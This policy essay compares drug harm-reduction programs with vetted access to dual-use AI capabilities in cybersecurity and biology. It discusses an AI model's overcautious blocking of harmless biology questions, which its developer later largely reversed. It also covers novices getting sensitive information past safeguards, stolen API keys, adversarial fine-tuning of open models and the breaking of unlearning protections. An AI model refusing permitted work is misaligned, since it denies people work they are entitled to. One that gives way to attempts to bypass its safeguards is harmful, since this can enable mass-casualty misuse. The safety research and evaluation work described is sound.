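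People still buy the same illegal drugs under decriminalization, but decriminalization can reduce harm if people become more willing to seek help or if the government spends the savings on treatment.

Portugal changed its drug law and expanded treatment and needle exchange at around the same time. From July 2001, people caught with up to ten days' supply of a drug went before a local commission instead of a criminal court. The commission, which usually includes a health or social work professional, could refer them to treatment, impose a penalty or suspend the case. *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (Hughes and Stevens, 2010) found small increases in reported drug use among adults but reductions in problematic use, opioid deaths and HIV infections in the following years. The study could not separate the effects of the legal change from those of the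 new services, so supporters who credit the law alone go beyond the evidence. The policy remains in place, and in 2023 Portugal loosened the ten-day limit so that holding more is no longer automatically a crime.

British Columbia's shorter experiment began on January 31, 2023, when adults were allowed to possess up to 2.5 grams in total of certain drugs, including opioids, cocaine and methamphetamine. The Georgia Straight's *BC's upcoming illicit drug exemption is not decriminalization* (2023) argued just before the change that the term "decriminalization" overstated it. In May 2024, after complaints about drug use in hospitals and parks, the province had possession in public places made illegal again. *BC NDP are weaponizing drug law to cover their healthcare and housing failures* (BC Healthcare Staff, 2024), a statement by eleven workers and students, accused the government of blaming drug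 users for its own failures. The province let the rest of the exemption expire in January 2026. A second study by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a further rise in opioid hospitalizations after decriminalization but no clear change in deaths.

Oregon's Measure 110 took effect in February 2021. It replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. Few called, and most of the money for new services arrived late. Overdose deaths rose steeply, and in 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, starting September 1.

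Researchers disagree about how many of those deaths the measure caused. Spencer (2023), in the *Journal of Health Economics*, compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and attributed 182 additional deaths in 2021 to the measure, a rise of about 23%. Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, used the same general method and found no significant effect in the first year.

Fentanyl complicates any such comparison because it spread later in the western states than in the East. An eastern state that fentanyl had reached years earlier can't show what would have happened in Oregon without Measure 110. Zoorob and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, used laboratory tests of drugs seized by police to date fentanyl's arrival in each state. Fentanyl began spreading rapidly in Oregon in the first half of 2021, within months of the new law. Once they adjusted for fentanyl's spread,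 the association between the measure and overdose deaths disappeared.

This study is the most persuasive of the three because it accounts for the most likely alternative explanation. However, the two changes came so close together that it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Oregon therefore provides little evidence that decriminalization caused deaths and no evidence that it prevented them.

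### Conditions for success

The programs with the best results tended to share five conditions. Most vetted AI programs meet them only in part.

| Condition | In supervised heroin treatment | In vetted AI access |
|---|---|---|
| A defined population already using | Long-term users who had failed other treatment | People who already do security work, plus impostors who claim to |
| A safer substitute | Heroin of known dose and purity | Usually a stronger model, safer only because of monitoring |
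| Supervision at the point of use | Staff can treat an overdose within minutes | Filters act at once, but human review may take hours |
| Attached services | Medical care, counseling and methadone | Some tools and credits, but few people to make repairs |
| Control of diversion | Patients inject at the clinic | Controls protect the login but not the finished exploit |

The first condition limits how much new use a program creates. *Client satisfaction among participants in a randomized trial comparing oral methadone* reports that the Canadian heroin trial accepted only people aged 25 or older who injected opioids daily, had been dependent for at least five years and had tried treatment at least twice. Almost nobody would become addicted in order to qualify. Requiring applicants to have a security certificate and past clients works similarly, though it establishes their occupation but not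 their intentions.

Diversion is harder to control for AI than for heroin. A patient takes the whole dose at the clinic, so there is none left to sell. A security tester who asks a model for a working exploit leaves with a file that anyone can copy. Even a provider that monitors every request can't control what happens to that file, just as a doctor can't control what happens to take-home pills. Replacing access keys every week limits how long someone can share access to the model, but it doesn't stop them from sharing output the model has already produced.

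The heroin clinics met all five conditions at once, so it is difficult to tell which matters most. RIOTT provides a partial answer. Its patients on injected methadone had the same supervision and services as those on heroin, but they did not do significantly better than patients on oral methadone. Close supervision seems to achieve little if people don't want what the program supplies. For AI, this suggests that a monitored model that refuses too often will not keep security workers from using open-weight models, however well the rest of the program works.

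### Patients, attackers and professionals

Heroin treatment reduced theft because patients had been stealing largely to pay for drugs, and a free supply removed that motive. Monitored access to an AI model would not remove an attacker's motive, which is the harm itself or the money it brings, and a better model would make the attack easier. The closest parallel is people who break into companies only to get access to a model, as ShinyHunters members did when they used a victim's key. Giving them their own accounts would end those thefts but also help them with other attacks.

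Supervision also depends on cooperation. Patients at the clinics want a nurse to notice if they stop breathing, and they have little reason to avoid being watched. An attacker tries to look like an ordinary customer, so the clinics' record of no deaths under supervision doesn't show how many attackers an AI provider would stop. The patients who sold their hydromorphone are, if anything, a better comparison, because they had a reason to deceive the program. Doctors saw them regularly but apparently failed to stop many of them until the rules changed.

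The results transfer better to dual-use professionals. Like a heroin patient, a hospital's security worker already needs the product, would rather get it legally and loses little by giving her name. The trials suggest that many such people will use a legal supply instead of an unmonitored one if the legal supply is good enough, but that some will not bother. Most of the six trials had trouble finding enough patients even though they offered free heroin, and Strang and colleagues conclude that the heroin's appeal often could not make up for such a highly structured program. Visiting a clinic several times a day is a much greater burden than using a security key, but the hospital can also get a substitute more easily and at less risk than a heroin user can.

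AI providers could test this with a randomized trial, as the heroin researchers did. When more qualified security teams apply than a provider can review at once, the provider could choose at random which to admit first. After three months, researchers would compare how many serious flaws the admitted and waiting teams had fixed, and how much of their work each group had done on open-weight models. The trial would show how much vetted access helps defenders and whether it keeps them on monitored models. It would show almost nothing about attackers, so the effect on them would need a separate test.

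## Capabilities for which one failure could be catastrophic

Harm reduction tolerates some continued misuse, which is harder to accept when a single case could kill millions of people. If a heroin clinic fails to notice that a patient is selling doses, the damage is limited to the people who take them, but an AI provider that fails to notice someone using its model to prepare a biological weapon could contribute to a pandemic.

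### Why averages mislead

Suppose a program gives 10,000 vetted biologists access to a strong model, and their faster research saves 500 lives a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone in the program uses the model to cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, 20 times the lives saved. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how nearly all the expected harm can come from an event that will probably not happen in any given decade.

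This program would have a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years without a disaster. If it did, it would have saved 5,000 lives and its record would look perfect. It would break even only if the yearly risk were below 1 in 20,000, and nobody could confirm that from experience, because 95% confidence would require about 60,000 years without a disaster. Needle exchange staff, by contrast, can count infections every year and correct their mistakes.

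Monitoring would also have to be extremely good. If it prevented 90% of these pandemics, the expected toll would still be 1,000 deaths a year, twice the number of lives saved.

The same reasoning can justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough catastrophe, since nobody knows the true probabilities. It also ignores the chance of an extremely good outcome. If a natural pandemic of the same size has a 2% chance of happening each year, research that cut its death toll by 5% would save 10,000 lives a year on average, as many as the program puts at risk. The argument therefore needs evidence that a model brings attackers closer to having a weapon, and that a restriction would hinder them more than it would hinder vaccine research.

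A strict ban on these capabilities is consistent with the goal of harm reduction, because it may reduce total harm more than any other policy. But the risk of catastrophe from a single failure rules out a program that catches most misusers and learns from the ones it misses.

### What tests on novices have found

Researchers measure uplift by giving some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. The novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as the others, and almost 90% of those with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite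 the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work seems to be much harder to learn from a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks related to handling viruses. Only 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (about five). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

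The trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because the person to worry about may be a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge, and average results for novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help that person.

Models have also improved since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, since the resulting restrictions frustrated paying customers.

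### How developers restrict help with biology

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added biological safeguards to new models before they had proof of such uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies did so because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Waiting for proof would have made little sense, because the clearest proof would be an attack.

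Anthropic took this further with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology blocked. A classifier flags clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and sends them all to the less capable Claude Opus 5. The wide margin allowed Anthropic to release the model for other work, and it estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

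The line is hard to draw more precisely because medicine often starts from dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A malicious state program can also describe its work in the same terms as a university laboratory. US intelligence agencies believe several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs.

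In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists therefore cannot yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

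The update suggests that Anthropic could have avoided many of its original refusals. Most of the requests it unblocked were probably never dangerous, so the risk of a rare catastrophe gave little reason to refuse them. That risk is a much stronger reason to refuse the dual-use research that remains blocked.

### Vetted programs for life scientists

A vaccine researcher whose work falls in the blocked area can now apply for vetted access, as a hospital's security worker can. OpenAI offers several routes, including its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. The company acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, only eligible institutions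 can use that model, and some applicants may have to wait.

A month later, OpenAI began sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers who work on pandemic preparedness. It also offered federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Both steps address the argument that restrictions could hold back defenses against pandemics.

| Program | What it offers | Who can get it |
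|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models for biological work | Vetted organizations |
| GPT-Rosalind preview | OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences | Eligible institutions |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | Vetted developers of pandemic defenses |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Vetted life scientists |

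OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has the most detailed public terms. The applicant must prove its identity and show that its research fits its institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, public health and supervised teaching. To address the risk that an employee misuses the access, OpenAI also asks the organization to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, limits on what staff with special privileges can do alone, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must report any suspected unauthorized access or misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

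The customer also has to cover certain costs if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms and harms a third party. That gives a university a reason to supervise its staff, but the incentive is weakest for a pandemic, the most important outcome to prevent, because no university could pay for the damage.

Anthropic's program includes Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but without some of Fable's safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires 30 days of data retention by default. Anthropic plans to offer customer-controlled storage, which might suit a drug company that does not want to hand over unpublished research.

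Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of protein design, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A vetted scientist doing this kind of work may therefore benefit more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model. The small gap also means that restricting only the best model would achieve little if a developer left the next-best one without safeguards.

Unvetted access is far more widespread than vetted access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions while biologists were mostly limited to Opus models. Expanding vetted access cautiously makes sense when a single failure could be disastrous, but it also delays the benefits.

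### Managed access to biological design tools

The risk comes from both general chatbots and specialized AI tools that scientists use to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. Many of the specialized tools are free to download. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, has proposed rules for them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the tools into four risk levels and calls for stronger checks at each level.

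| Risk level | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | No check | No check |
| 2. Low | Identity and a relevant affiliation | No check |
| 3. Medium | Also a reason to use the tool | Identity and a relevant affiliation |
| 4. High | Also a specific project that needs it | Also a reason to use the tool |

API use needs fewer checks because the developer keeps control of the model. At level 2, an institutional email address may be enough. At level 3, the developer might call the applicant, look at a government ID and check for publications. For a level 4 download, the developer would also verify the grant or project plan and perhaps speak to a colleague.

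A tool belongs at a higher level if it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Three features add to the concern: new laboratory data that nobody else has, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, so most biologists would notice little change.

Some developers already restrict access to a model's weights more tightly than use of the model. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through its servers, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. Both safety and commercial interests influence such choices.

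The proposal is hard to apply because many developers lack the expertise to judge how dangerous their own tool is, and no established method exists for assigning the levels. It also lets verified users download even the most dangerous tools, even though a license that forbids sharing cannot recover a leaked file. The paper mentions a better option for these tools, which is to let researchers work with the weights on protected servers that block copying.

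Strict checks could also shut out scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, especially in the Global South. Several experts interviewed for the paper wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to evaluate applicants' information. Hosted tools can help these scientists, since a laboratory without expensive computers can use an API to access a model it couldn't run itself.

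### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Open-weight developers need protections that remain after someone downloads the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising one, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. In the studies that Tse and colleagues review, models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to teach them harmful skills far better than models given safeguards afterward, and they perform as well on unrelated tasks. Erasing knowledge after training has worked much worse. In one case, further training on only ten unrelated examples broke the protection.

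Filtering can also require little computing power. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of what was needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better when developers remove most of a scientific field than when they target a narrow topic. However, one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to determine why.

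A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a prompt or connects the model to a search tool. They have to find the material first, which is an obstacle for a novice but a small one for a state laboratory. Filtering also makes a model less useful to a vaccine researcher. A developer could partly solve this by publishing a filtered model and giving vetted scientists hosted access to an unfiltered one. Some researchers are trying to confine sensitive abilities to a part of the model that developers can leave out of a public release, but they have done this only at a small scale.

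A developer that wants these abilities can leave the data in. More than 100 scientists have therefore called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for biological tools, particularly those that deal with pathogens. Controls would work best on new laboratory results, because data that people have already copied around the world would be nearly impossible to withdraw.

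Developers can test what protection remains by attacking their own models before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 and only slightly better than other open models, which supported the decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. The comparison covered only models of that time, so developers need to repeat it for each stronger release.

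### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for offering a dangerous technology under supervision is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that had the technology agreed to share it. The five recognized nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament.

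Sharing civilian nuclear technology may have helped some countries develop nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a weapon, especially if they faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, was associated with a higher risk. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

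Other researchers have challenged this conclusion. Some argue that countries already interested in weapons may seek civilian help as a cover, so that interest could explain both the help and the weapons. Others argue that the type of help matters. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states were more likely to acquire weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as help with weapon design or with plants that produce bomb material. On this view, suppliers should restrict sensitive assistance but can supply ordinary reactors more freely.

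Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argued that a civilian program also restrains a country from building weapons, because it makes a secret weapons program easier for outsiders to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The point about detection is the nuclear version of the argument for visibility and the most relevant reply for AI.

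Comparing recipients with other countries can also miss the bargain's worldwide effect. Without the offer of technology, fewer governments might have joined the treaty or accepted inspectors, so sharing it could have lowered the risk worldwide even if it raised the risk in some countries. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the treaty.

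Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had serious gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program while it belonged to the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Both countries had learned from civilian nuclear technology before outsiders could stop them. Similarly, a biologist who loses access to an AI model keeps what they learned from it.

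The sensible lesson for AI is to supply the service without the means of reproducing it. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without owning an enrichment plant, and a scientist can use a hosted model without having its weights. But AI use is harder to monitor, because a provider has to judge what someone intends to do with an answer, while nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium.

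### Licensing laboratories and people

American law already requires vetting for laboratory work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Congress tightened the rules on these agents after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the people who handle them must pass a federal security check.

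Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, used publication records to examine how the two laws affected research into anthrax and Ebola. They compared author turnover in these fields with turnover in research on a common bacterium that the laws did not restrict. The restricted fields grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. Research did not become concentrated in a few privileged laboratories, the outcome critics had feared.

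But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal funding as before. More authors also left the field than in the comparison group, and American scientists collaborated less with foreign scientists on some anthrax research.

The rules probably did not cause all of the extra cost. The government was spending far more on biodefense at the time, and some of that money went to new laboratories or to work that takes longer to produce papers. More funding also tends to produce less once the best projects have been funded. Still, the study suggests that a field can survive strict licensing if the government pays for it, though a small university that wants vetted AI access may not get such help.

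Nobody can count the attacks that licensing prevented, and licensing does not stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters, although a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, checking his credentials would not have helped, because they were genuine. OpenAI's requirement that organizations watch for insider threats addresses this risk better than an identity check.

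### When open models have the same capability

Critics of restriction can argue that this vetting will soon be pointless. The leading open-weight model is only about three months behind on Raschka's general index, so it already scores higher than Fable 5 did in June. That index doesn't specifically test biology, and filtering could leave a model strong at programming but weak at virology. But if an open model matches Fable 5 in biology, no classifier will screen its users' requests, and a ban on hosted models will provide very little protection.

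A restriction can still be worthwhile if the substitute is somewhat weaker. In the earlier example, the program put 10,000 lives a year at risk and saved 500. If an open model let the same people do 90% as much harm, a hosted provider that refused everyone would prevent only 1,000 expected deaths a year and could do nothing about the other 9,000. Preventing those 1,000 deaths would still be twice the benefit lost by refusing the biologists. Refusal stops being worthwhile once the open model is more than 95% as dangerous, or at a higher percentage if the biologists can use it too.

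Protection would then depend mostly on other barriers. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed with or without AI. Screening DNA orders is probably the most useful of these barriers. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Carter and Butchello note that, for a risky order, companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used.

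If barriers fail independently, their effects multiply. Suppose refusals, DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work each stop 90% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 then gets past all three. If open models remove refusals as a barrier, the figure rises to one in 100, and screening would have to stop 99% of attempts to restore the original level. In reality, the barriers do not fail independently, because a well-funded state program could probably overcome all of them.

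DNA screening is not yet strong enough for that role. In *Anthropic report*, the American physician Gounder (2026) pointed to gaps in screening and in the federal rules for risky research, and noted that Anthropic had acted voluntarily when it blocked five worrying uses of Claude. The 2024 US screening framework covered buyers with federal research funding but not private buyers. AI also makes screening harder. A study led by Microsoft found that design tools could disguise some dangerous sequences from the screening software. Suppliers updated the software, which then caught most of these sequences but not all.

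Tse and colleagues count mandatory screening of DNA orders as part of a society's resilience, which helps determine how capable a model a developer can safely publish. Better screening would therefore make open release easier to justify. But published weights reach every country at once, including those where nobody screens orders, so a developer should judge the risk by the protections in the least protected countries.

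### Why cyber capabilities are different

Many of the same companies use vetting for both cyber and biology capabilities, but the case for broad access is stronger in cybersecurity. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the repair to every customer, which makes an attacker's knowledge of the flaw much less useful. There is no equivalent way to protect people from a pathogen, because a new vaccine usually takes months or years to develop and distribute, and it cannot help those who have already died.

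Defenders also use cyber capabilities more directly. The hospital's security worker may need to reproduce an attack to confirm that her network is safe, and almost every organization with computers has a similar need. Anthropic gives this as its reason for expanding its cyber program, writing that "defenders also need access to the best tools". Vaccine researchers need dangerous knowledge too, but there are fewer of them, and most work at institutions that already have biosafety rules. Limiting advanced biological help to vetted organizations therefore excludes fewer of the people who could use it well. OpenAI lets independent security researchers join Daybreak Blue as individuals, but its biology program accepts only organizations.

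Cyberattacks are also common enough that a provider can loosen its safeguards, watch for an increase in break-ins, and tighten them again if it sees one. It can't test safeguards against pandemics this way because a single failure could be catastrophic.

Catastrophic risk varies within both cybersecurity and biology. An attack that shut down power and water across a large region could kill many people before anyone restored them, and some hospitals take months to install a software update. Explaining a blood test to a patient, however, creates no catastrophic risk. Developers should therefore base restrictions on the worst plausible result of a capability and whether anyone could reverse it, which may mean stricter rules for attacks on power grids than for most of biology.
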